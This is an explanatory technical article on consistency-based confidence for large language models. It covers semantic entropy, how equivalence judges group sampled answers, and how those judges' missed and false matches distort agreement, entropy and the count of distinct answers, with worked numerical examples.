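# How errors in judging whether two answers mean the same distort consistency-based confidence

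## From repeated answers to a confidence score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently whether or not they have the facts right. One common way to estimate how far to trust an answer is to ask the model the same question several times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers vary, and the degree to which they agree is used as a measure of confidence, called consistency-based confidence. Ten answers with the same meaning suggest that the model has settled on an answer, while widely differing ones suggest that it is guessing. The method is appealing largely because it requires only the model's text, with no reference answer or access to the model's internals.

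A program first samples several answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten per question in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. An equivalence judge, which may be a small classifier or another language model, then determines which answers mean the same. The program groups the matching answers and computes a score from the group sizes. The answer shown to the user may be the most frequent one or, as in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, an extra one drawn with very little randomness.

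How the system uses the score depends on the application. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which the system compares the score with a fixed threshold and gives either the answer or "I do not know". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that the system can revise the answer, ask the user to clarify the question, or go back over its reasoning.

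Every later step uses the judge's decisions without checking them. If the judge mistakes two wordings of one answer for two different answers, the error changes the groups and therefore the score.

### Ten answers, four scores

A model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times might return "Canberra" twice, "It's Canberra", "That would be Canberra", "The capital of Australia is Canberra", "Canberra is the capital", "Sydney" twice, "The capital is Sydney", and "Melbourne". A human reader would at once sort these into six answers for Canberra (the correct answer), three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. In the notation used here, n is the number of answers, nᵢ is the size of group i, and pᵢ = nᵢ/n is its share.

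The agreement rate is the probability that two sampled answers mean the same. Ten answers make 45 pairs. Fifteen of those pairs lie inside the Canberra group and three inside the Sydney group, so the estimate is 18/45 = 0.40. The general formula is Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]. (Summing the squared shares, Σ pᵢ², gives 0.46 instead, because that sum also pairs each answer with itself.)

The majority share is the fraction of answers in the largest group, max pᵢ, which is 0.6 here. The number of groups, 3 here, is a cruder score because a single "Melbourne" answer adds as much to it as six "Canberra" answers.

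Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution of a model's answers over meanings, entropy being the standard measure in information theory of how spread out a distribution is. Its discrete version uses nothing but the group shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy H runs from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when no two do, so a high value indicates doubt. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a study of when a system should pass a query to a more capable model, divides H by ln n so that runs with different numbers of samples can be compared. For the Canberra question, this gives 0.39.

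| Score | Grouped by meaning | Grouped by exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Majority share | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Number of groups | 3 | 8 |
| Entropy over the groups | 0.90 | 2.03 |

None of these numbers measures correctness. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the majority share as their confidence score and point out that a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample. They also prove that this score is too high on average in small samples, even if the judge makes no mistakes. The program uses the same ten samples to pick the largest group and to measure its share, so it tends to pick a group that chance has made larger. A model that splits evenly between two answers has a true majority share of 0.5, but ten samples give about 0.62 on average. Wang and colleagues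 also try choosing the answer on one batch of samples and measuring its share on another, which tends to underestimate the majority share somewhat. The pairwise estimate of the agreement rate does not have this upward bias.

### What it takes to mean the same

The right-hand column of the table shows the result of comparing answers only as strings, which makes a model that favours Canberra two to one over Sydney look almost completely unsure. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives a similar example with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over the three wordings is 0.94, the same as if the answers were Paris, Rome and London. When the two Paris answers are counted as one, the entropy falls to 0.33. Removing filler words would fix that case, but it would not be enough to match "10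 cents" with "$0.10", a pair that Liang and colleagues use.

Kuhn and colleagues use an entailment test, which counts two answers as meaning the same if each implies the other. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies that Paris is the capital of France.

Sameness of meaning is treated here as an equivalence relation. Every answer means the same as itself (reflexivity). If A means the same as B, then B means the same as A (symmetry). If A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C (transitivity). Together these properties guarantee that each answer belongs to exactly one group. Without that guarantee, the shares pᵢ need not add up to 1.

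A judge compares answers in pairs, and its verdicts can be inconsistent with one another. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The judge treated the two as different, and the entropy was high enough to flag the answer as unreliable, although the reference answer was 1998. A more lenient judge would match "1998" with "1 October 1998", but presumably also with "3 March 1998". Transitivity would then require the two dates to match each other, which they don't. The rule that turns pairwise verdicts into groups determines how to resolve such conflicts.

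### The second judge

The equivalence judge compares samples with one another. To test how good the resulting confidence is, researchers also need a correctness judge, a program or model that compares the model's answer with a reference answer. The equivalence judge is used whenever the system runs, but the correctness judge is normally used only in evaluation, where the right answers are already known. Mistakes by the equivalence judge change the confidence itself, while mistakes by the correctness judge change the labels researchers use to check it.

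Few researchers label correctness by hand. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 judged correctness automatically. The most common automatic methods were language models (26 papers) and measures of word overlap (19).

The same prompt can compare sampled answers with each other and check an answer against the reference. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, takes a question and two responses and outputs yes or no for whether the responses mean the same thing. If the reference answer replaces the second response, the output becomes the correctness label. Farquhar and colleagues instead used separate models, GPT-3.5 to test entailment between samples and GPT-4 to compare answers with the reference. If one model does both jobs and handles dates badly,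 for example, the same weakness can distort both the confidence score and the correctness label.

### Calibration and AUROC

With a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each question, there are two standard ways to grade a confidence score.

Calibration is how closely confidence scores match the share of answers that are right at each level of confidence. For example, 60% of the answers with a confidence of 0.6 should be right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A bin where the average confidence is 0.62 and half the answers are right has a gap of 0.12.

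A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes a predictor that ignores the question and always reports the model's overall accuracy. If the model gets 70% of questions right, the predictor gives every answer a score of 0.7, whether right or wrong, and its calibration error is zero.

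AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) detects this. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers have confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. Five of the six right-wrong pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The constant predictor gets 0.5, which is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so squaring them all would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. This makes it suitable for semantic entropy, where a value of 0.90 is not a probability and so can't be compared with the share of right answers. One only has to reverse the sign, so that low entropy counts as high confidence.

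### Where semantic entropy came from

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Earlier methods computed entropy over word sequences, so their scores combined uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it. The original version of semantic entropy adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the sampled answers in each group with the same meaning, so it requires access to those probabilities. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. Counting the groups did nearly as well, at 0.79. Ten samples contained 3.89 distinct answers on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The gap between the two methods was wider on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. Counting groups scored 0.66 there, and semantic entropy scored 0.77.

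Farquhar and colleagues, three of whom had written the earlier paper, described the method in *Nature* in June 2024. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed produces a different answer. A model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the protein variant KRAS G12C (correct) on one try and G12D on the next. The method cannot detect consistently wrong answers, such as misconceptions learned in training.

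The evaluation covered five question sets and six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier that read the model's internal states gave 0.687. The difference of about 0.1 between the two entropies is a fair rough measure of how much grouping answers by meaning helped when an imperfect judge did the grouping. The models date from 2023, so these scores may not carry over to current systems. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the original, which made the method usable with models that expose only their text.

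### The same problem in databases

Judging whether two answers mean the same is closely related to entity resolution, or record linkage, in which statisticians decide which database records refer to the same person or thing. Records correspond to answers, and the people or things they refer to correspond to meanings. Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, trace the field's foundations to the 1940s and 50s, when an early study linked birth records to marriage records. Census offices need entity resolution because parents and universities both report the same student. Investigators in El Salvador needed it to count the people killed in the country's civil war, since several witnesses might report the same victim with different details.

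Exact comparison fails for names much as it fails for "Paris". The US state of Georgia required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, so a typing error could put a voter's registration on hold. Binette and Steorts attribute about 670,000 cancelled registrations in 2017 to the rule. Large databases contain far too many pairs of records to compare them all, so practitioners first apply blocking, a quick filter that selects which pairs to compare. Ten answers make only 45 pairs, so a judge can compare every pair without blocking.

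Harron (2022), in *Data linkage in medical research*, sorts the outcomes of linkage into a two-by-two table, which carries over directly to answers. Suppose a judge goes through the 45 Canberra pairs, of which 18 truly match and 27 do not, and gets four of them wrong:

| | Truly the same | Truly different |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calls them the same | correct match: 15 | false match: 1 |
| Judge calls them different | missed match: 3 | correct non-match: 26 |

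Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly same pairs that the judge labels the same, 15/18 ≈ 0.83. Specificity (Sp) is the share of truly different pairs that it labels different, 26/27 ≈ 0.96. Harron advises linkage researchers to pay less attention to specificity, because non-matches usually far outnumber matches in databases, so specificity looks excellent almost regardless of linkage quality. That advice does not transfer well to pairs of answers. Two-fifths of the Canberra pairs are true matches, and when the model gives the same answer to a question every time, all the pairs are.

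Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. In an example from Harron, a strict threshold for linking keeps false matches below 1% of links but misses 40% of the true matches, while a loose one finds 90% of the true matches but raises false matches to 30% of links. Equivalence judges often use a threshold too. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals*, two answers count as the same only if a classifier puts the probability of entailment above 0.5 in both directions.

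A judge's error rate can also vary from pair to pair. In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) let the probability of a false match depend on the two meanings involved, since a judge may confuse close meanings more often than distant ones. For example, it may confuse 1 October with 2 October in the middle of two long sentences more often than it confuses Canberra with Melbourne. A single figure for Sp averages over close and distant pairs, so its value depends on which pairs were in the test.

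## Kinds of equivalence judge and their measured error rates

Equivalence judges range from plain string comparison to a language model that sorts a whole list of answers. Published tests of judges report accuracies including 84%, 94% and 99.31%. These figures differ at least partly because the tests counted different things and used different answers.

### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest judge checks whether two strings are identical, usually after some cleanup such as ignoring capitals and punctuation, so that "Canberra." matches "canberra". A looser version measures how many words two texts share and accepts the pair above a threshold. According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025), Kuhn and colleagues marked an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3. ROUGE-L finds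 the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and takes the harmonic mean of the fractions of the two texts that it makes up. "Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" share one word and score 0.29, just below the 0.3 threshold. "The capital of France is Rome" and "The capital of France is Paris" share five of their six words and score 0.83.

Another approach is to reduce each answer to a short standard form, such as "Canberra" for "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and check whether the forms are identical. A simple rule can extract the form if the answers have a fixed format, such as a final number in a marked box, and a language model can do it otherwise. Ten answers need only ten extractions, and the verdicts can't contradict each other because they depend only on whether the forms are identical. The hard decisions are made during extraction,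 such as whether to shorten "1 October 1998" to "1998".

An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The judge measures the distance between two lists and calls the answers the same if the distance is below a threshold. However, answers can be similar without meaning the same thing. "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra" are on the same subject and differ by one word, so their lists may well be close together.

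An entailment model reads two texts in order and labels the relation as entailment, contradiction or neutral. To apply the two-way test of Kuhn and colleagues, the judge runs the model on each pair in both orders. The test is strict about detail. The two dates in the BSkyB example fail it because "1998" does not imply "1 October 1998". Most researchers use a model from the DeBERTa family, which is small and needs little compute. Judging 45 pairs takes at most 90 runs.

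A general-purpose language model can also judge equivalence from a prompt containing the question and two answers. With some prompts, the model directly judges whether the answers mean the same. With the prompt McCabe and colleagues took from Farquhar and colleagues, it decides whether the first answer entails the second, using the same three labels as an entailment model, so this check must also be run in both directions. A large language model needs more computation per comparison, but it has more world knowledge and is more likely to recognise "the Big Apple" as New York.

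The prompt can also contain all ten answers, numbered, with an instruction to return them in groups. One call then replaces up to 90 calls, and the model can use the other answers to judge how much detail matters. The output is a proper grouping as long as every number appears exactly once. A program has to check this, since a model can drop an answer or list it twice. This method also produces no pairwise verdicts to inspect when a group looks wrong.

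Sometimes the same model writes and judges the answers. In Matta and colleagues' main experiments, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking produced 16 answers per question and also grouped them.

### Tests against a reference answer

Two large tests covered correctness judges, which decide whether a model's answer matches a reference answer. This is much the same task as judging whether two model answers mean the same, although references tend to be shorter and tidier than what a model writes.

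In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how often string matching rejects correct answers in visual question answering, where a model answers short questions about an image. In one case, the benchmark marked a model's correct answer, "Air France", wrong because the reference answer was "Airfrance". The researchers collected about 37,000 answers that the official scoring of six benchmarks had rejected and gave each one to DeepSeek-Chat, a language model, along with the question and the reference answer but not the image.

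On ST-VQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, DeepSeek accepted 28% to 48% of the rejected answers from the four open-weight models. On the machine-generated part of ChartQA, where most answers are numbers, it accepted 0% to 4%. The damage from string matching evidently depends heavily on the kind of answer.

The measured error rate also depends on the denominator. InternVL3's official ST-VQA score, for example, was 84.3%. DeepSeek accepted 47.7% of the remaining answers, which raised the score by 7.5 points to 91.8%. These missed matches make up 47.7% of the string matcher's rejections, 7.5% of all its decisions, and about 8% of the answers it should have accepted (assuming the ones it did accept were right). Ye and colleagues re-examined only rejected answers, so their audit could not find false matches.

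Better rules helped only a little. Ye and colleagues wrote rules that trimmed the model's answers, for example from "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." to "May 3, 2006", and rules that accepted more forms of the reference. Together these recovered 17% of the missed matches that DeepSeek had found. Many of the rest involved paraphrases or alternative names.

Human reviewers checked DeepSeek's verdicts on 570 answers that string matching had rejected. They judged 97.6% of the answers DeepSeek accepted to be right, and DeepSeek accepted 95.5% of the answers they judged right. These figures and the reported kappa of 0.917 (a measure of agreement beyond chance) fit a table of 321 correct matches, 15 missed matches, 8 false matches and 226 correct non-matches. That gives a sensitivity of about 0.96 and a specificity of about 0.97, though neither covers the easiest matches, which string matching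 had already accepted. A second language model, from Moonshot, gave the same verdict as DeepSeek on 89.5% of the full set, so one of the two must have been wrong on the other 10.5%.

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, used GPT-5 to mark answers to mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam. For the 227 problems whose answers are whole numbers, they checked GPT-5's marking against simple rules that extracted a final number from each response and compared it with the reference answer. The rules found a number in 70,431 of 95,072 responses and agreed with GPT-5 on 99.31% of those. GPT-5 was more lenient in 351 of the 483 disagreements, accepting an answer that the rules rejected, and stricter in the other 132.

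Most of these disagreements look like failures of the rules. When the response was a bare answer or had its answer in a marked box, the rules and GPT-5 disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 responses. The other 463 disagreements came from looser rules that took a number from an answer-like phrase or the last line. In these cases, the rule had typically picked up an intermediate result from a long derivation. That makes a right answer look wrong, so GPT-5 appears lenient for accepting it. This may be why the lenient disagreements outnumber the strict ones by nearly three to one.

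Even so, the 99.31% figure gives neither sensitivity nor specificity, because Park and colleagues do not break the comparison down by right and wrong answers. Assuming all 351 lenient verdicts were false matches, GPT-5 accepted 1% of the wrong answers if half of the 70,431 answers were wrong, but 5% if only a tenth were. The check also used whole numbers, which are easier to judge. It left out 112 problems, mainly ones with fractions or algebraic expressions as answers, for which a judge has to recognize equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5.

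### Pairs, groups and questions

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, tested how accurately a DeBERTa entailment model groups answers by meaning. The model grouped ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Claude 4.5 then checked whether each group contained only one meaning and whether different groups had different meanings, and the researchers reviewed its labels by hand. They report a clustering accuracy of 94%.

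Most of the errors were missed matches among refusals, where the entailment model put different long-winded ways of saying "I don't know" into separate groups. Matta and colleagues discard refusals before computing confidence, which should avoid this error but leaves fewer answers to count.

The 94% is the accuracy of the entailment model. Claude was only the auditor, so the figure is not evidence that language models group answers well. The reviewers also started from Claude's labels, so they may have missed some of the errors Claude missed.

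Lamb and colleagues also do not say whether the 94% is a share of groups or of questions, and the difference matters a lot. Suppose a judge sorts the ten answers about Australia's capital correctly, except that it puts "Canberra is the capital" in a group of its own. The groups then have 5, 1, 3 and 1 answers instead of 6, 3 and 1.

| What the audit counts | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 40 of 45 | 89% |
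| True groups recovered whole | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Questions grouped without error | 0 of 1 | 0% |

A low error rate per pair can spoil a large share of the groupings. If a judge got each pair wrong 1% of the time, independently, it would get all 45 pairs right on only 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 64% of questions. To get them all right on 94% of questions, it would need an error rate of about 0.14% per pair. Real errors are not independent, because one awkwardly worded answer can cause several, so the true gap between the error rates per pair and per question is probably smaller. Even so, getting every pair right on 94% of questions would be much better than getting 94% of pairs right. If the 94% came from only 100 questions, its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 88% to 97%.

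An audit could instead check whether the confidence score came out right, but the result would then depend on which score it checks. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bases one of its confidence measures on the size of the largest group and the total number of samples. If a judge splits the three Sydney answers into two groups, the grouping is wrong but this measure doesn't change.

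McCabe and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs. They built POTATO, a set of 131 questions that each have several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered every question 100 times, and a human annotator sorted the answers by meaning. The researchers then compared several automatic methods with the human groups. These are their averages for questions where the answers had more than one meaning:

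| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one pair at a time | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
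| Embeddings, no fixed radius | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs on which the method and the annotator agree. The Fowlkes–Mallows index excludes pairs that both the method and the annotator label as different. It is the square root of the product of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of the method's matches that are true. Normalised mutual information measures how much of one grouping can be inferred from the other, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

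The entailment model scores highest on pairwise agreement, GPT-4o-mini on mutual information, and embeddings with a radius of 0.075 on the Fowlkes–Mallows index. At their best settings, embeddings score close to the other two methods. But their results depend heavily on the radius, and finding the best radius requires human labels.

The bottom of the range shows that some of these measures can give poor methods high scores. If 60% of the answer pairs for a question truly match, a useless method that puts every answer in one group would have a pairwise agreement of 0.60, a Fowlkes–Mallows index of 0.77 and a mutual information of zero. Embeddings with a radius of 0.15 do only somewhat better than this, despite a Fowlkes–Mallows index of 0.79.

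McCabe and colleagues give separate figures for questions where all the answers had one meaning, but these are hard to interpret. Pairwise agreement falls from 0.80 to 0.76 between the two widest radius settings, even though a wider radius merges more answers and should therefore raise agreement on these questions. The comparison also relies on one person's judgment of which answers mean the same, and GPT-4o-mini was judging its own output. Neither McCabe and colleagues nor Lamb and colleagues tested a language model that groups a whole list at once.

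### Why the mix of pairs matters

Even with the unit fixed, accuracy depends on how many of the pairs in the test truly match. If s is the share of truly same pairs, then

accuracy = s × Se + (1 − s) × Sp

Take a strict judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and a lenient judge with the two values swapped:

| Share of pairs that truly match | Strict judge's accuracy | Lenient judge's accuracy |
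|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The lenient judge is far better than the other at the top of the table and far worse at the bottom, even though both judges stay the same from row to row. An audit's choice of questions could therefore determine which judge looks better.

For a single question, s is the agreement rate that a perfect judge would measure among the sampled answers. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on how consistent the answering model is. If the model always gives the same answer, the pairs test only sensitivity, and a judge that called every pair the same would get a perfect score. Calling every pair different would also earn a perfect score if all ten answers differed, because the pairs would then test only specificity.

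It is therefore risky to assume that a judge's accuracy on one set of questions will hold on another. POTATO's questions tend to elicit different answers from a model, while a trivia question with one well-known answer produces mostly matching pairs. A judge with a pairwise agreement of 0.84 on POTATO could do much better on trivia if its mistakes are mostly false matches, or much worse if they are mostly missed matches.

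## How wrong judgements change agreement, entropy and the count of distinct answers

Missed matches make a model's answers look more varied than they are, and false matches make them look more alike. How much a score changes depends on how consistent the answers actually are, so the same judge can understate agreement on one question and overstate it on another.

### Agreement

Let A be the true agreement rate. A pair truly matches with probability A, and the judge then calls it the same with probability Se. It truly differs with probability 1 − A, and the judge then wrongly calls it the same with probability 1 − Sp. On average, the observed rate is therefore

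observed agreement = Se·A + (1 − Sp)(1 − A)

In the earlier example with four wrong verdicts on the Canberra pairs, Se was 15/18 and Sp was 26/27. The formula turns the true rate of 0.40 into 0.36, which matches the 16 of 45 pairs that the judge called the same.

*Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (Yu and Liu, 2026) treats the judge as a noisy channel, which makes the formula easier to read. The judge calls any pair the same with a base probability of 1 − Sp, which rises by Se + Sp − 1 if the two answers share a meaning. The observed rate is therefore linear in A, and equals 0.02 + 0.93A when Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.98. The table compares this judge with the strict and lenient judges from the previous section.

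| True agreement | Se 0.95, Sp 0.98 | Strict: Se 0.80, Sp 0.98 | Lenient: Se 0.98, Sp 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Each judge overstates agreement below a certain level and understates it above that level. The two errors cancel at A = (1 − Sp)/[(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)], which is 0.286 for the judge in the second column. This level is 0.09 for the strict judge and 0.91 for the lenient one, so on almost every question the strict judge understates agreement and the lenient judge overstates it.

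The formula gives an average and holds even if the judge's errors are correlated. It applies to the raw verdicts, before any program uses them to group answers. If Se and Sp are known and constant, one can also solve it for A.

The judge's error rates may not be constant. In *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026), Yu and Liu let sensitivity differ from one meaning to another, since judges' reliability varies with features such as answer length. Suppose 60% of the answers have one meaning and 40% another, so that the true agreement A is 0.52. One meaning is expressed in short answers and the other in long ones, and the judge makes no false matches. If it recognises 98% of matching pairs among short answers but only 70% among long ones, the observed agreement is 0.46 when the majority answers are short and 0.41 when they are long.

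Knowing the sensitivities would not fully solve this problem, because the program has no record of which meaning an answer has and so can't tell which sensitivity applies to a verdict. Yu and Liu give an example with three meanings that fits a judge with a false-match probability of 0.1 and sensitivities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. This judge calls pairs the same exactly as often when the meanings have shares of 51%, 45% and 4% as when they have shares of 63%, 13% and 24%, although the entropies are 0.84 and 0.90. Yu and Liu's statistics on sets of three or four answers can't separate the two distributions either, but those on sets of five can. Liu and colleagues find a smaller loss of accuracy when the false-match probability depends on the pair of meanings.

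These results concern judges that are barely better than chance. When a judge gets most pairs right, its verdicts mostly show which answers belong together, and the ambiguity matters much less.

### Entropy

Suppose a group has share p and the judge breaks off a fraction s of it. One term in the entropy sum, −p ln p, becomes two terms, for shares sp and (1 − s)p, and the other terms stay the same. The difference simplifies to

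increase in entropy = p·h(s), where h(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

The function h, called binary entropy, is zero when s is 0 or 1 and peaks at ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when the split is even. A merge is a split in reverse, so joining groups with shares p and q lowers the entropy by (p + q)·h(p/(p + q)).

Here is what a few errors would do to the Canberra question:

| Judge's error | Groups | Agreement | Majority share | Entropy |
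|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, 1 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Splits off one Canberra answer | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Merges Melbourne with Sydney | 6, 4 | 0.47 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Merges Sydney with Canberra | 9, 1 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

Wrongly separating one answer from its group adds more entropy when the group is larger. In a sample of ten, the error adds 0.14 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) if the group had two answers, 0.27 if it had six, and 0.325 if it had all ten, in which case the entropy should have been 0. A model that really gave one different answer in the ten would get the same 0.325, so nothing computed from the group sizes can tell the two cases apart.

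Wrongly merging two answers can cause a larger error in one step. If a model gives each of two answers five times in ten samples and the judge merges them, the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0, and the model looks completely certain.

Matta and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of error can distort their confidence scores. They are reassured by the 94% accuracy that Lamb and colleagues reported, but that test did not cover language-model judges like theirs.

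Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, proves that the error in the entropy is at most a constant times the share of answers put in the wrong group. Random judge errors also average out in large samples, since each answer is compared with many others. Under Liu's assumptions, the error they cause in the entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled answers.

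With ten answers, the limit is too loose to help. For the Canberra groups, it allows one misplaced answer to change the entropy by up to 1.23, but the entropy of three groups can't exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The proof also assumes that the number of groups is known, so it doesn't cover the stray groups that cause much of the distortion.

### Which questions move, and in which direction

When all ten answers mean the same, judge errors can only raise the entropy, because there are no separate meanings to merge. Errors can only lower it when all ten differ, since no two answers share a meaning that could be split. For questions in between, the entropy can move either way. Judge errors therefore pull the highest and lowest entropy scores toward the middle.

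If judging errors compressed the scores equally for every question, the ranking of questions would stay the same. This is true of agreement on average, because measured agreement rises in a straight line with true agreement as long as Se and Sp are constant and add up to more than 1. But the judge may make several errors or none on any particular set of ten answers, so the ranking can still change.

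Suppose a judge makes no false matches but fails to match 5% of answers with anything, independently of one another. Its sensitivity is then about 0.90, since both answers in a pair have to escape this fate. Compare a question on which the model was unanimous with one on which it split nine to one. A perfect judge always gives the unanimous question the lower entropy. With the imperfect judge:

- the order is right 72% of the time
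- the two questions tie 22% of the time
- the order is reversed 6% of the time.

Counting ties as half, as AUROC does, the score for telling these two kinds of question apart falls from 1 to 0.83.

Wrong splits are less likely to reverse the order of two questions when their true entropies are further apart. Three answers would have to be wrongly split off, each into its own group, for a unanimous question to have higher entropy than one that truly split five-five. But a single wrong merge of the two halves gives the five-five question the same entropy as the unanimous one. Which error matters more therefore depends on the mix of questions. If a model gives the same answer every time on most questions, splits are the only possible error on those questions.

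The number of groups is even more sensitive to wrong splits, because each answer wrongly separated from its group adds one to the count, whatever the group's size. In the trivia test by Kuhn and colleagues, samples contained on average two more distinct answers when the model was wrong than when it was right, so two such errors are enough to give a typical right answer the count of a typical wrong one.

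### Too few samples

Entropy calculated directly from the group shares is called the plug-in estimate. It is too low on average even with a perfect judge, because a small sample misses some meanings the model would occasionally give. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the true entropy is 0.69, but ten samples give 0.64 on average. With ten equally likely answers, the true entropy is 2.30 and ten samples give 1.77 on average.

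*Complexity in animal communication* (2013) gives the standard first-order correction, which adds (M − 1)/(2n) to the entropy estimate, where M is the number of categories that can occur and n is the number of samples. With ten samples, this adds 0.05 for two meanings and 0.45 for ten, close to the true shortfalls of 0.05 and 0.53. But M is usually unknown, and a small sample may not contain every category. McCabe and colleagues calculate when this becomes a problem if the r-th most common meaning has a probability proportional to 1/r. With as few as five meanings, the rarest is expected to appear less than once in ten samples.

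Splits raise the entropy, so they can hide the plug-in formula's downward bias. With two equally likely answers, splitting one answer off a group of five adds 0.25 to the entropy. If that happened on about a fifth of such questions, the average entropy would be roughly right, but the scores for individual questions would be no better. McCabe and colleagues similarly note that many missed matches could make the final estimate too high despite the formula's downward bias.

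Small samples and judge errors both narrow the range of entropy scores, and they don't cancel at either end of the scale. When a model always gives the same answer, there are no unseen meanings to bias entropy downward, so nothing offsets the increase from splits. When a model gives many different answers, the downward bias is largest. Splits add little entropy there, and false matches lower it further.

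The pairwise estimate of the agreement rate has no small-sample bias, which leaves only the judge's errors to worry about.

### Estimating the meanings that did not appear

One way to correct for unseen meanings is to count the meanings that appeared exactly once. If there are many, more meanings probably remain unseen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this idea during wartime code-breaking, as Chiu and Chao (2016) recount in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, and ecologists now use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

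Let f₁ be the number of singletons, meaning groups with only one answer. The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next answer will have a new meaning as f₁/n. The remainder, C = 1 − f₁/n, is called the coverage of the sample. Dividing the number of observed groups k by the coverage gives an estimate of the total number of meanings:

k/C = kn/(n − f₁)

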